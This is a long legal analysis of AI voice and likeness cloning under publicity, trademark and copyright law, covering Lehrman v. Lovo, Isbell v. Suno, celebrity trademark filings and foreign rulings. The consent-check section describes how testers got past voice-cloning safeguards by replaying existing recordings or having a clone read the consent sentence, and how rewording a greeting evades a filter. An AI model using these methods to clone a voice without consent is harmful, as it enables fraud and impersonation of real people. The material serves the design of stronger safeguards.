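Graham and Clay both applied the transformative-use test to the painting and got opposite answers. The California Supreme Court adapted the test from copyright's fair-use defence in 2001, in the case about Three Stooges T-shirts. A judge considers whether the celebrity's likeness is one of the "raw materials" of an original work or "the very sum and substance" of it. Part of the reasoning is that a parody or a distorted portrait is a poor substitute for ordinary memorabilia, so it takes few sales from the celebrity.

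An artist's skill does not protect a literal portrait from a publicity claim, but the portrait can be protected if its context gives it a new meaning. The California court gave Andy Warhol's celebrity portraits as an example.

Graham saw a collage about a historic sporting event, with a message that Woods would one day join the champions pictured above him. Clay saw Woods in his red shirt, holding his famous swing, with faint golfers in the background. Clay treated the test as partly quantitative and found that the literal depiction of Woods predominated.

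This disagreement suggests that the test would be hard to turn into software. A provider could train a classifier on images that courts have called transformative or not, but there are few such rulings, and here two judges would have given the same picture opposite labels. A cruder rule is more practical. The provider could be strict when the output is only a realistic face or voice of a named person, and more lenient when the person is one element in a larger scene.

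Even that rule fails when an output filter sees only part of the work. In 1997 a Los Angeles magazine ran a fashion article with sixteen digitally altered film stills, one of which put Dustin Hoffman's head, from *Tootsie*, on the body of a male model in a silk gown. Hoffman sued, and the Ninth Circuit held that the article had full First Amendment protection because it mixed fashion with humour and comment on classic films. A filter checking that image alone would have found a realistic fake of a famous actor in a designer dress, which a dress shop's advertisement might also contain.

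### Jack Daniel's and the dog toy

VIP Products sells a squeaky dog toy shaped like a Jack Daniel's whiskey bottle. The label reads "Bad Spaniels" and, in place of "Old No. 7", "The Old No. 2 On Your Tennessee Carpet". A trial judge found that the toy was likely to confuse buyers and to harm the whiskey's reputation by linking it to dog excrement. The Ninth Circuit disagreed on the law, applying the Rogers test to the infringement claim and holding that a parody is a noncommercial use and so cannot dilute a trademark.

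In *Jack Daniel's Properties, Inc. v. VIP Products LLC* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected both conclusions in an opinion by Justice Kagan. The Rogers test does not apply when the defendant uses the mark as a brand for its own goods. A parody used as a brand is also not exempt from dilution, because Congress expressly limited the parody exemption to other uses. VIP had conceded that it used the Bad Spaniels name and design as its own brand, so the Court sent the case back to the lower courts.

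Kagan called the opinion narrow and took no position on whether the Rogers test is right in other cases. A guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Resolving Conflicts Between Trademark and Free Speech Rights* (2023), criticized the opinion for leaving many important questions open. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment, *Jack Daniel's Properties, Inc. v. VIP Products LLC*, argued that the court had misread the noncommercial exclusion and given trademark owners more power to suppress speech they dislike.

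Rush would probably still win today, because he sold the prints under his own name and Woods was the subject of the painting, not its brand. The ruling matters more for someone who builds a product around an imitation. Suppose a company launches a comedy podcast hosted by an AI clone of a film star and sells it under her name. If her name is a famous mark, calling the show a parody will not exempt the company. A comedian who uses the same clone for one sketch, in a show under his own name, can still claim the exemption, even if the audio is identical.

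### What McConaughey and Swift filed

In January 2026 several news outlets reported that Matthew McConaughey had obtained eight trademark registrations as a defence against AI imitations. Interaksyon's *Taylor Swift files to trademark her voice, likeness* quotes his aim of "a clear perimeter around ownership". Buckland and Chelliah (2026), in *Much Ado About McConaughey*, describe a more modest set of rights. Some of the registrations are sound marks, including one for his catchphrase "Alright alright alright" from the 1993 film *Dazed and Confused*, which covers entertainment services. The others are motion marks, trademarks for moving images such as the roaring lion at the start of MGM films. McConaughey's are clips a few seconds long that show him, for example, standing on a porch or sitting in front of a Christmas tree. They cover downloadable recordings about self-help and entertainment.

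Swift's company filed three trademark applications on 24 April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that two are for sound marks, of Swift saying "Hey, it's Taylor Swift" and "Hey, it's Taylor". In the recordings she then promotes her album *The Life of a Showgirl*. The third is for a photograph of her on stage with a pink guitar. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, all three relate to entertainment services. The firm also describes a more conventional dispute from February 2026, when Swift challenged a logo for a brand called Swift Home because its lettering was too close to her signature, and the applicant abandoned it.

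Other performers have since filed trademark applications. *Lionel Richie Files To Trademark His Voice & Choruses Of Hit Singles* (Varvaris, 2026) describes the singer's filing in June. On 20 November the actress Julia Louis-Dreyfus applied to register her image, a spoken introduction to her podcast, and scenes from the sitcoms *Seinfeld* and *Veep*.

### Could dilution reach a clone?

There is a reasonable argument that it could. Graham's general rule in the Woods case was about every image of a person, and it left room for a particular image that the owner uses consistently as a mark. Registering a recording is an attempt to fit that exception. Sounds can be trademarks, as the NBC chimes are. Buckland and Chelliah point out that other courts, scholars and the trademark office have been more willing than Graham to treat a person's likeness as a mark, and that models and performers have often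 registered images of themselves.

A dilution claim would also suit some of the harm. An "AI-generated" caption might defeat a claim that depends on confusion, but not necessarily a dilution claim, because a listener can know that a voice is fake and still connect it with the singer. Explicit deepfakes of Swift could be called tarnishment. If thousands of synthetic Swifts open with "Hey, it's Taylor", the greeting will become a less reliable sign that a message is from her, which is close to blurring. The trademark lawyer Josh Gerben suggested in CFJC Today's *Taylor Swift Trademarks Voice And Likeness To Combat AI Misuse* (2026) that Swift could, in theory, claim that any use of her voice that sounds like the registered mark violates her rights.

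Gerben was more cautious by November. He asked whether a clone of Louis-Dreyfus reading an entirely different sentence would infringe a registration of her podcast introduction. "We simply don't know," Gerben (2026) wrote in *Julia Louis-Dreyfus Files 4 Trademarks to Fight AI Infringement*, because no court has ruled on it. He was discussing infringement, but the same doubt applies to dilution, which depends on similarity between two marks. A clone of Swift's voice offering a loan would use none of her registered words. To win, she would have to persuade a court that the mark is the voice itself, which raises the same problem that defeated Woods.

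Fame is probably a greater obstacle. Swift is one of the best-known people in the world, but she would have to show that the general public recognises her recorded greeting as a sign of the source of goods or services. McConaughey's catchphrase is famous, but many people may know it only as a line from a film. Buckland and Chelliah add that the film's studio may have a better claim to it than he does. Hardly anyone could recognise a clip of him on a porch as a brand.

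A defendant can also argue that it is not using a mark. A fan who makes Swift's voice sing a sea shanty is using the voice only to sing, unlike the meditation app in the earlier example, which uses the clone as its own brand. If the fan gives the song away, the use is probably also noncommercial.

Even a successful claim might add little. Buckland and Chelliah found the excitement about McConaughey puzzling because he could already sue for violation of his right of publicity, false endorsement, and infringement of an unregistered mark. A dilution claim doesn't require registration either, though registration helps as evidence and is one factor a court may consider in deciding whether a mark is famous.

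As of early December 2026, no court was known to have ruled on a dilution claim over an AI imitation of a person. In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, a suit over cloned voices, the federal trademark claim was for false endorsement.

### The four requests

The **bank advertisement** is commercial, and the user has named the singer, so intent is clear. But the provider still has to know whether the singer owns a famous mark and whether the advertisement would use something similar to it. If the singer is Swift and the script begins "Hey, it's Taylor", she has an arguable claim. If the singer is Waits, the claim probably fails, because he is not a household name and has no single sound the public treats as his brand. The sound-alike rule protects both singers, so a provider that already refuses such requests gains nothing by adding a dilution check.

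Dilution law hardly applies to the prompt for a gravelly-voiced blues singer. The public cannot tell from a style of singing who made a record, and the user has not asked for any mark. Dilution would become an issue only if the output happened to reproduce a famous registered sound.

The senator sketch falls within the exclusions as parody and often as noncommercial use. The senator's name and voice are also unlikely to be marks, since they do not identify goods for sale. This is the only request that dilution law handles better than a simple name filter would. The result might change if the user sold a series under the senator's name, but the senator would still need a famous mark.

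A trademark dilution claim over a private person's voice fails at the first element, no matter how accurate or harmful the clone is. If the user plays the clone to the speaker's grandmother and asks for money, the law that applies is fraud.

### From the statute to a filter

The most direct way to apply dilution to people is a short blocklist, perhaps fifty entries long. A provider could commission a national survey, list the names and voices that most American adults recognise, and refuse to imitate them. At the music service imagined earlier, cutting the list from 5,000 voices to fifty would reduce the number of songs wrongly blocked to about fifty a day, few enough for a person to review each one.

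But such a list is only loosely related to the statute, because the survey would measure whether people recognise a celebrity, while dilution depends on whether they recognise a mark. A name filter also blocks many lawful uses. Someone who asks an image generator for Tiger Woods at the 1997 Masters, with six past champions in the sky, wants something very like the painting the Sixth Circuit protected.

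A provider could instead compare its outputs with registered recordings. It could store Swift's two greetings, for example, and block an output only when both the words and the voice match. This would stay close to the trademark and produce few false matches, but it would be easy to evade, because a scammer could change the greeting to "Hi, Taylor here" and go on to the sales pitch.

Celebrities may be able to limit AI imitations without a court ruling. Gerben notes that many AI platforms have their own intellectual property policies, and he describes the hope that a trademark filing will prompt them to restrict similar images and sounds. That could well work, since a platform loses little by blocking one more celebrity. But platforms may enforce rights that do not exist. An application is only a request, and Gerben doubts that Louis-Dreyfus can own a scene from a sitcom. A provider would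 do better to treat a filing as notice that a person objects to imitation, and then decide under publicity law what to block.

Either way, only people with a brand and a trademark lawyer benefit. Dilution protects only household names, which excludes Waits, regional newsreaders, most voice actors, and foreign stars the American public does not know. Registration doesn't help private people, because a trademark has to identify goods or services, and someone who has only used their voice to talk to friends and family has nothing to register.

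## Lehrman v. Lovo: a company that sold cloned voices

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are New York voice actors. Lehrman has worked on television shows including *Blue Bloods*, and Sage has voiced advertisements and a Marvel video game, but few listeners could name either of them. In 2024 they sued Lovo, whose text-to-speech software lets subscribers type a script and choose a voice to read it. They accused the company of cloning their voices and selling the clones. In July 2025, Judge J. Paul Oetken of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed about half of the case. The claims he let proceed do not depend on fame or trademarks.

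### From Fiverr to "Kyle Snow"

Oetken (2025), in *Opinion and Order*, took the facts from the actors' complaint, as judges do when a defendant asks them to dismiss a case before trial. In October 2019 a user called "tomlsg", who the actors say was Lovo co-founder Tom Lee, contacted Sage on Fiverr, a website where freelancers sell their services. He told her he wanted test scripts for radio advertisements and that nobody outside the company would hear the recordings. Sage asked whether he would broadcast them, received the same assurance, and sold them for $400.

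In May 2020 an anonymous Fiverr user hired Lehrman for $1,200 to make recordings for "research purposes only". Lehrman asked the user to guarantee that they would not use the scripts for anything else or rearrange them, and the user did. Lovo's lawyer later identified the user as a Lovo employee.

In July 2023 the actors heard an episode of the podcast *Deadline Strike Talk* whose narrator sounded just like Lehrman. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had helped produce the podcast, confirmed that the narration came from a paid Lovo subscription. The actors then found that Lovo was offering a clone of Lehrman as "Kyle Snow" and a clone of Sage as "Sally Coleman". Lovo had also played one of Sage's original recordings next to her clone in a pitch to investors. Lovo told their lawyer that it had permission, that the two voices sold poorly, and that it had removed them. The actors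 say the voices stayed available and that Kyle Snow was the software's default voice.

Lovo's reply also conceded that it had made both characters from the Fiverr recordings. Defendants in sound-alike disputes can argue that the resemblance is a coincidence, but Lovo had given up that argument before the case began.

### The claims that failed

The actors' false endorsement claim failed, but Oetken accepted two points that could help other performers. He saw no reason to exclude voices from section 43(a) of the Lanham Act when courts already protect faces under it. He also held that a plaintiff doesn't have to be a celebrity, as long as enough people would recognise the voice and be confused.

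The trademark claim was difficult because a trademark identifies who is behind a product, and a voice actor's voice is the product itself. Oetken relied on a 1990 ruling about a baseball calendar with three photographs of Babe Ruth. Ruth was recognisable, but the photographs were part of the calendar's content and did not indicate its publisher. Lovo's subscribers were likewise paying for the sound of Kyle Snow, and the complaint did not show that anyone treated that sound as a brand. The same distinction would be an obstacle to a dilution claim.

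Oetken worried that if he ruled the other way, Sage could sue a newcomer who naturally sounded like her, since the Lanham Act doesn't require intent. Trademark rights can also change hands. Jacques Cousteau assigned his to the Cousteau Society, which later successfully sued his granddaughter over the use of his name and likeness in her own business. An actor who signed away such rights in her voice might face a dispute over her own work.

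The newcomer example is a good argument against letting anyone own a vocal quality such as huskiness. It is a less convincing argument against protecting actors from clones made from their own recordings, because the newcomer has copied nothing. But false endorsement depends on what consumers believe, not on how the defendant made the sound, so the Lanham Act gives a court little room to treat the newcomer and the clone differently.

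Oetken also rejected the actors' other Lanham Act claim, for false advertising. The actors argued that the invented names were lies, but Lovo had openly advertised its voices as clones. They also objected to its promise that subscribers would receive "all commercial rights". Oetken held that this was a statement about licensing, and that the Act covers only false statements about a product's characteristics or origin.

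The actors made four copyright claims, and only one went forward unchanged:

| Claim | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lovo used Sage's own recording to promote itself | Went on | Lovo copied the recording itself, and its licence did not cover promotion |
| Lovo trained its model on the recordings | Dismissed, but the actors could try again | The complaint did not explain what training involves |
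| The clones' new speech infringed the recordings | Dismissed | The law allows a new recording to imitate the sounds of an old one |
| Lovo helped subscribers to infringe | Dismissed | The complaint described no subscriber who had copied an original recording |

The third result rests on section 114(b) of the Copyright Act, which has long protected cover bands and impressionists. Oetken held that it applies equally when a machine does the imitating. A service that compares its output with a library of copyrighted recordings would therefore have found nothing wrong with the Kyle Snow voice, which was reading words Lehrman had never recorded.

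Oetken also dismissed the fraud claim because it mostly restated the broken promises covered by the contract claim. Several other claims, such as unjust enrichment, failed because New York's publicity statute displaces them.

### The claims that went on

The most important surviving claim was under New York's publicity statute, sections 50 and 51 of the Civil Rights Law. Lovo's main defence relied on section 50-f, which covers digital replicas of dead people. Lovo argued that since the legislature had mentioned replicas only for the dead, it must have meant not to cover replicas of the living.

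Oetken rejected this because living people already had protection. In 2018 New York's highest court held, in a suit by the actress Lindsay Lohan over a video-game character, that a computer-generated image can count as a "portrait". Lohan still lost, because the character was not recognisably her. The legislature therefore had no need to add replicas of living people. Oetken saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly than "portrait", so he read it to include clones.

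Selling the clones under invented names did not protect Lovo. New York courts have often dismissed suits over fictional characters who share a few traits with a real person, but Oetken distinguished those cases from copying an entire voice. He wrote that letting a company escape liability by renaming the voice would open a "massive, judicially created loophole". To show that people could recognise the clones, the actors cited statements from industry professionals and Lovo's own marketing, which had called its copies "practically indistinguishable" from real voices.

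Lovo also argued that the actors had sued too late. A claim under section 51 expires one year after first publication, and Lovo had been using the voices publicly since 2020. But republishing starts a new one-year period, and Oetken thought this exception might well apply because the software kept producing new clips in the actors' voices. If other courts agree, a company could face claims for as long as its generator offers someone's voice.

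**Contract.** New York requires a signed written record of some long-lasting agreements, and Lovo said the actors had none. Oetken found that the Fiverr messages could be enough, even though Lovo's side had signed them only with usernames. Fiverr's terms gave voice-over buyers only basic rights, which excluded commercials, and Lovo admitted it had not bought the more expensive packages.

The consumer-protection claim concerned Lovo's promise to subscribers of full commercial rights. A subscriber who used the Kyle Snow voice in an advertisement could be liable to Lehrman under section 51, so subscribers had paid for something worth less than Lovo said. The actors could sue over this as competitors, because customers might not have left them for a clone if they had known about the legal risk.

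All of this was a ruling on whether the claims were plausible. No jury heard evidence on any of them.

### Lovo's bankruptcy

The actors filed a new complaint on 31 July 2025, according to the docket timeline in *lerhman v lovo*, a page on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI lawsuits. They were trying to repair their claim about training. Lovo asked Oetken to dismiss that claim again. It argued that the actors' sources described no copying of actual sounds, according to MLex's *Lovo moves to dismiss amended US infringement claims from voice actors* (2025).

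Oetken never ruled on the request. Lovo filed for Chapter 7 liquidation on 27 May 2026 and notified the court in its *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026) that the filing automatically paused the suit. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reported that Oetken stayed the case the next day, less than three weeks before a hearing. Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at only $17,788, presumably because the actors' claims did not yet have a fixed value. Miami Herald's *AI voice cloning firm Lovo Inc. collapses in Chapter 7 bankruptcy* reported that the court had listed the bankruptcy as a "no-asset" case, in which creditors should expect little or nothing.

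Lehrman and Sage therefore have a useful ruling but may never collect much money. The stay protects Lovo and its property but not its former subscribers, though pursuing thousands of podcasters and small businesses would be slow and unpopular. If the voice clone files are among Lovo's assets, the trustee winding up the company could in principle try to sell them, and the actors would need the bankruptcy court's permission to act against the company's property.

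Other performers are bringing similar cases against companies that can pay. MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reported in August that Google and Meta wanted federal judges to dismiss suits by book narrators and others over the use of their voices to develop AI. *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reported that a California state judge refused in October to throw out a suit by David Greene, a former National Public Radio host, over a voice in Google's NotebookLM.

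### What a filter would have missed

Blocking celebrity names would not have stopped Lovo's clones, since neither actor would have been on the list. Adding every working voice actor would have failed too, because subscribers picked "Kyle Snow" from a menu and never typed the names Lehrman or Sage. Filtering by name can fail even when the target is famous. Brittain (2024) reported for Reuters that, according to the complaint, Lovo also offered celebrity sound-alikes called "Barack Yo Mama", "Mark Zuckerpunch" and "Cocoon O'Brien". A filter looking for exact matches would have missed all three.

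An output filter that compares voices could have recognised Lehrman's, but only if someone had already supplied a sample of his voice and marked it as protected. Lovo had a sample and was using it to make the clone.

A check therefore belongs where a recording enters the system, and it would have had to cover what the speaker had agreed to, as well as whether he had agreed to something. Lehrman willingly made his recordings and was paid for them, so they would have passed a check for consent to the recording alone. If Lovo's system had refused to build a voice until the speaker read aloud, "I agree that Lovo may sell a synthetic copy of my voice to its customers," Lehrman would almost certainly have refused, since he had asked for written assurances before delivering just a few scripts.

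But Lovo's own staff collected these recordings, and a company that wants to mislead a speaker can skip its own consent check. These checks work best against customers. They help against a provider mainly if an outsider, such as a regulator or a large client, can demand the consent record for every voice the provider offers. Lovo's subscribers had good reason to ask for these records, since they were risking lawsuits themselves.

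### How well consent checks work

In March 2025 the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports published a test of six voice-cloning products: Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. The testers tried to clone an employee's voice with each product, using existing audio, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concluded that four of them failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

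| Product | What it required | What the testers found |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Speechify | A ticked box or similar declaration | Nothing technical checked the declaration |
| Resemble AI | A recording made in real time | They played an existing recording from a computer |
| Descript | A recording of a set consent statement | Hard to fake without a clone from another service |

The details of the two stricter products come from NBC Miami, which called Descript's safeguard "somewhat effective". IT Brew reported that Consumer Reports thought users could easily get around it. Both descriptions seem fair, because someone can defeat Descript's check by making a clone on a service that only requires users to tick a box, then having the clone read the statement.

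Two of the six products had a safeguard beyond a declaration, and only one of those two was hard to get past. The test was small, used one employee's voice, and covered the products as they were in March 2025. It didn't measure how often people misuse them. But one successful clone is enough to show that a tick box doesn't stop someone who is willing to lie. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, had earlier tested six cloning tools on politicians' voices and concluded that they were "wide-open to abuse in elections", as quoted in OPB's *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards* (2024).

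Requiring the speaker to read a randomly chosen sentence within perhaps thirty seconds defeats the trick that worked on Resemble AI, because nobody has an old recording of the target saying those exact words.

Checking the reading is also much easier for software than scanning every output for protected voices, because it takes one comparison per upload instead of thousands. Suppose a service receives 10,000 uploads a day, 500 of them from people who are trying to clone someone else's voice and read the sentence in their own. If the software wrongly accepts one impostor in 1,000, one gets through every two days on average. If it wrongly rejects one honest speaker in 50, 190 people a day have to read the sentence again.

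Impostors who use another clone to read the consent sentence are harder to stop. They can make that clone on their own computer with an open-weight voice model, which won't ask for consent. The provider can run a synthetic-speech detector on the consent recording, but detectors make mistakes, and newer clones may get past them. The effectiveness of a provider's check therefore depends partly on how careful its competitors are. Still, having to use two tools and beat a time limit would probably put off many casual users, such as a teenager who wants to fake a recording of a classmate saying something humiliating.

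### The private person's voice

The fourth test request, a clone of a private person's voice from an uploaded recording, failed the Midler test and could not succeed under dilution law. The speaker has a much stronger claim under Oetken's reading of the New York statute, because fame doesn't matter, an invented name is no defence, and friends and colleagues can testify that they recognise the voice.

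Section 51 covers advertising and trade, so it would reach a user who put a neighbour's cloned voice in a commercial, but not one who used it for a fraudulent phone call. It is unclear whether a provider that only returns a clone to the person who uploaded the recording would be using the voice for trade. Oetken had no reason to decide that, because Lovo chose the voices, named them and sold them to everybody. A provider that added the clone to its public menu would be doing what Lovo did.

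However these points are settled, a provider should refuse to clone an uploaded voice until the speaker has passed a live check. The check takes less than a minute for someone cloning their own voice, and it requires anyone cloning another person's voice to involve that person. The provider should also collect a signed form listing the permitted uses, because the New York statute requires written consent and a spoken sentence alone may not satisfy it.

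The rule would turn away some people with good reasons to clone a voice. Someone who has lost their speech to motor neurone disease may want a voice built from old home videos but cannot read the sentence aloud. A widow may want to hear her husband read a poem. These requests are rare enough for staff to review with documents, which is slow but better than a tick box that anyone can use.

### Berlin and Tokyo

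Courts in Germany and Japan have reached similar results by different routes. On 20 August 2025 the Berlin regional court Landgericht Berlin II ruled for a voice actor known in Germany as the voice of Bruce Willis. A YouTuber had used an AI imitation of his voice in two political videos that also drew viewers to an online shop. The court held that the general right of personality, which protects everyone in Germany, covers a person's voice, and that an AI imitation should be treated like an imitation by a human impersonator. It awarded the actor €4,000, the licence fee he could have charged.

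American courts have had to ask how the defendant made the voice. Hedwig's imitation of Midler fell outside the California statute, and Oetken stressed that Lovo had copied the voices whole. Under the Berlin approach, courts don't need to ask. That would suit an output filter, because software can measure how similar two voices are more easily than it can establish where one came from.

The Tokyo case concerned Kenjiro Tsuda, who voices Kento Nanami in the anime *Jujutsu Kaisen*. Yamaguchi (2026), in *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case*, reported that an anonymous TikTok account called "Nanami" had used a voice like his to narrate more than 180 videos about urban legends and the paranormal. The account had over 200,000 subscribers, and viewers often commented on the resemblance. The defence argued that the voice merely sounded like Tsuda's and that the videos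 had not harmed his reputation.

On 30 September 2026 the Tokyo District Court recognised publicity rights in a voice, in the first Japanese ruling to do so. Judge Aya Takahashi compared the voice to a portrait as a symbol of personality. She held that unauthorised use infringes those rights when there is an obvious intention to exploit the voice's commercial appeal. The court still rejected Tsuda's demand to delete the videos, because the account had already closed. A filter for the name "Tsuda" would probably have missed this case too, since the account used the character's name.

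The Tokyo rule helps well-known performers most, because a private person's voice usually has no commercial appeal to exploit. The German right also covers private people, though a court would find it harder to value a voice that nobody has ever paid for. For the fourth request, the law in Berlin and New York therefore offers the speaker more than the law in Tokyo.

In November 2026 British actors called for such a right in Britain. English law has no general right in a voice or likeness, so performers usually have to rely on passing off, which requires them to show that the defendant misled the public. Lehrman and Sage would have found that difficult, because Lovo told its customers that the voices were clones.

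## Isbell v. Suno: artists' names as prompts

Lovo's subscribers picked "Kyle Snow" from a menu without knowing whose voice it was. Suno makes whole songs from text prompts, and its users may type the name of the musician they want to hear. On 31 August 2026 four musicians filed a proposed class action against Suno in the federal court in Boston: Jason Isbell, an Americana singer-songwriter with six Grammys; David Lowery, who sings in Camper Van Beethoven and Cracker; the Texas blues musician Guy Forsyth; and the Florida saxophonist Eduardo Calle. They argue that Suno took their identities by building a model that responds to their names.

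No judge has ruled on that argument. Suno moved to dismiss the case on 3 November. On 24 November the musicians filed an amended complaint with sixteen more plaintiffs, including The Chicks and the estates of the salsa bandleader Willie Colón and the soul singer Sam Moore. Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion the next day because the new complaint had replaced the one it challenged. She did not rule on the merits, though *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026) describes her as keeping the case alive. Suno can raise the same objections to the new complaint.

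### How a name could work as a key

Rose, Zelcs, Wallenstein and colleagues (2026) set out the musicians' theory in their *Class Action Complaint*. Suno has not published its model's design, so the lawyers describe how comparable systems work.

A digital recording contains up to 48,000 numbers for each second of sound. A program called a neural codec compresses them into about 150 steps a second and gives each step a code, called a token. It builds the code in rounds. The first round picks the nearest of, say, 64 reference sounds, and each later round picks one of 64 refinements. Four rounds can distinguish 64⁴ sounds, or nearly 17 million. A second model then learns to predict each token from the tokens before it and from text that accompanies the recording:

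P(next token | earlier tokens, text)

If the text paired with certain training recordings includes "Tom Waits", typing that name later will push the model's predictions towards the sounds on those recordings. The plaintiffs' lawyers call the name a "retrieval key". They accept that a streaming service may use a musician's name to help listeners find the musician's own records, but they object that on Suno the name leads to something Suno made.

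The plaintiffs allege that Suno paired names with recordings in training, but only "on information and belief", meaning they believe it and cannot yet prove it. Suno has said it intentionally does not use artist names as a category of training metadata. Names could still have reached the model in other text, such as lyrics.

### What the names produced

The lawyers typed musicians' names into several versions of Suno and kept the songs, the written descriptions and the cover images. These are some of the results:

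| Musician | What Suno returned | How closely it points to the musician |
|---|---|---|
| Guy Forsyth | A song called "Guy Forsyth", described as blues-rock with a "swampy mid-tempo shuffle" | Apart from the title, it fits many blues musicians |
| Eduardo Calle | Latin jazz, with a picture of a saxophone and palm trees | It matches his genre, instrument and home state |
| The Chicks | Country-pop with a fiddle and layered female harmonies | It fits them and a number of other groups |
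| Buddy Guy | Chicago blues, with vocals that the lawyers compare to his | The genre is common, so the voice matters most |
| Tom Waits | Blues rock in what the lawyers hear as his half-growled voice | Very closely, if other listeners agree |
| Michael Jackson | "Glovebox Moonwalk", with a white glove on the cover | It could hardly be anyone else |

Using Isbell's name as a prompt produced a song called "Paper Bell", according to ROMBO Magazine's *Jason Isbell, Other Musicians Sue Suno for Training AI on Artist Identities* (2026).

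The lawyers don't claim that any of these songs copies a recording. They argue that because the prompt contained only a name, anything in the result that identifies the musician must come from Suno's design and training. That seems right for the moonwalk, but it doesn't show that the music model learned it from Jackson's records. A service can have a language model write the lyrics, title and description first, and any language model trained on an encyclopaedia article about Jackson could mention the glove. The music model might then receive only "1980s pop-funk", which is roughly what Suno says happens.

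An expert could test whether a singer's name affects the music beyond the genres Suno's software substitutes for it. Suppose the software turns the names of two salsa singers into the same list of genres. If the music model sees only that list, nobody should be able to tell which songs came from which name. The expert could make 200 songs from each name and 200 from the list alone, then use speaker-recognition software to compare the vocals with both singers' real voices. If songs made with the first singer's name consistently sounded more like that singer than the other songs did, the name must have affected the music in some way the list did not. The lawyers' examples can't settle this because the lawyers chose them from a larger set and had no control group.

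### Seventeen counts, none of them copyright

Sixteen of the seventeen counts concern publicity rights in fourteen states and Puerto Rico. Two of these are under New York law, one for living musicians and one for dead ones. The remaining count is under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act.

The publicity laws differ a good deal. Illinois protects any attribute that identifies a person to an ordinary listener, and Pennsylvania's definition of likeness includes a "substantially similar imitation" of a voice. The plaintiffs' lawyers acknowledge that Florida requires direct promotion and that Ohio and Texas require the identity to have already had commercial value, so they asked the court, as a fallback, to decide only the shared questions for those states. The Illinois counts come first, although none of the original four plaintiffs lived there. Suno objected that the plaintiffs could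 not sue under the laws of states where they did not live. The new plaintiffs come from ten more states.

The musicians do not allege false endorsement or trademark dilution. Where they write of "dilution", they mean that their identities have lost market value.

The biometric claim does not depend on what any user typed. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects a "voiceprint", and the lawyers suing Suno argue that it made one whenever it turned a singer's recordings into tokens and attached a name. This reading seems too broad. An MP3 file is also a compressed recording with the singer's name attached, and few people would call it a voiceprint. The claim would be stronger if Suno had computed a separate profile of each singer's voice.

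The musicians had practical reasons to avoid copyright claims. Record companies often own the recordings, but performers keep the right to their identity unless they license it. Copyright law also permits sound-alike recordings, as Lehrman and Sage found. Suno (2025) relied on that rule in its defence in *Justice v. Suno*, a copyright suit by other musicians.

An identity claim could also survive Suno's licensing deals. Warner Music Group said that under its agreement with Suno, artists would choose whether to allow the use of their names and voices. The lawyers treat that promise as an admission that a licence for recordings does not cover the performer's identity.

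Copyright law still matters in this case, even though the suit makes no copyright claims, because federal law displaces state claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Klein (2026), in *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*, reported Suno's argument that Congress chose not to protect artistic style and that these claims would create "a shadow state law IP regime".

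The Ninth Circuit rejected a similar argument in Waits's case, because copyright does not cover a voice. But in 2006 it held that copyright law displaced the publicity claim of the singer Debra Laws, who had sued Sony over a sample of her singing in a Jennifer Lopez record. Sony had a licence to use the recording. An objection to a song that imitates Isbell's voice resembles Waits's case, while an objection to what Suno learned from Isbell's recordings is closer to Laws's, at least where the record company has granted a licence. Neither ruling binds the court in Boston.

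### Naming a musician to describe a sound

Suno's lawyers wrote that there is "nothing unlawful" about using a musician's name to describe a sound, and that the First Amendment protects it. They compared a prompt to a producer asking a band for "more of a Jason Isbell vibe". They also said that users cannot prompt the model with an artist's name directly, because the software turns the name into general terms. "Duran Duran", for example, becomes "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock".

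The producer comparison fits a user who wants a mood and has no better words for it. But Young & Rubicam's instruction to Hedwig was also only a sentence naming a singer. The agency lost because of what it did with the recording, so a right to say "like Bette Midler" would not have helped it. Suno has a better argument than the agency did when its output is a song, since songs get much stronger free-speech protection than advertisements. Even so, its users' right to name a musician does not establish that Suno may sell an imitation of that musician's voice.

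Technology companies often argue that a prompt is the user's act, and the musicians' lawyers answered this in advance. They say that Suno built the response to artists' names before anyone typed one, and that this response makes its paid subscriptions more attractive. That fairly describes a product feature, but publicity laws generally prohibit *using* an identity, and a capability that nobody has used may not count. The lawyers typed the prompts in their examples themselves, so they have not yet shown how often customers ask for Guy Forsyth. Suno's logs may contain that information.

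When a user requests a bank advertisement in a named singer's voice, the singer's claim depends largely on how Suno converts the name. If the software really reduces it to "country, pop", the jingle won't imitate any particular singer, and the singer has no obvious claim. If the jingle still sounds like the singer, the bank is in the same position as Ford's agency. The user typed the name, but Suno received both the name and the bank's script, so it would have difficulty denying that it knew what the user wanted.

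The lawyers tried something very close to this. They used a Suno feature to save the vocals from a song generated for "The Chicks" and put them in a jingle with the words "Have you driven a Ford lately", an old slogan of the company whose commercials led to Midler's suit. They describe the result as a country sound with a fiddle and layered female harmonies. Midler had witnesses who mistook Hedwig for her. Without similar witnesses, the Ford jingle shows mainly that Suno can produce a country commercial, which is lawful.

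The musicians say they claim no ownership of any genre or style, and their argument about names would not cover the request for a "gravelly-voiced blues singer", which contains no name. But they also argue that Suno uses their identities every time the model generates music, because the model learned from them. On that theory, the blues request uses the identity of every blues singer in the training data, and the promise not to claim a genre means little. Suno could not comply by filtering prompts either, since the alleged wrong happens whatever the user types. The argument about names is narrower and more convincing, and Kelley could accept it while rejecting the other.

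### The name filter as evidence

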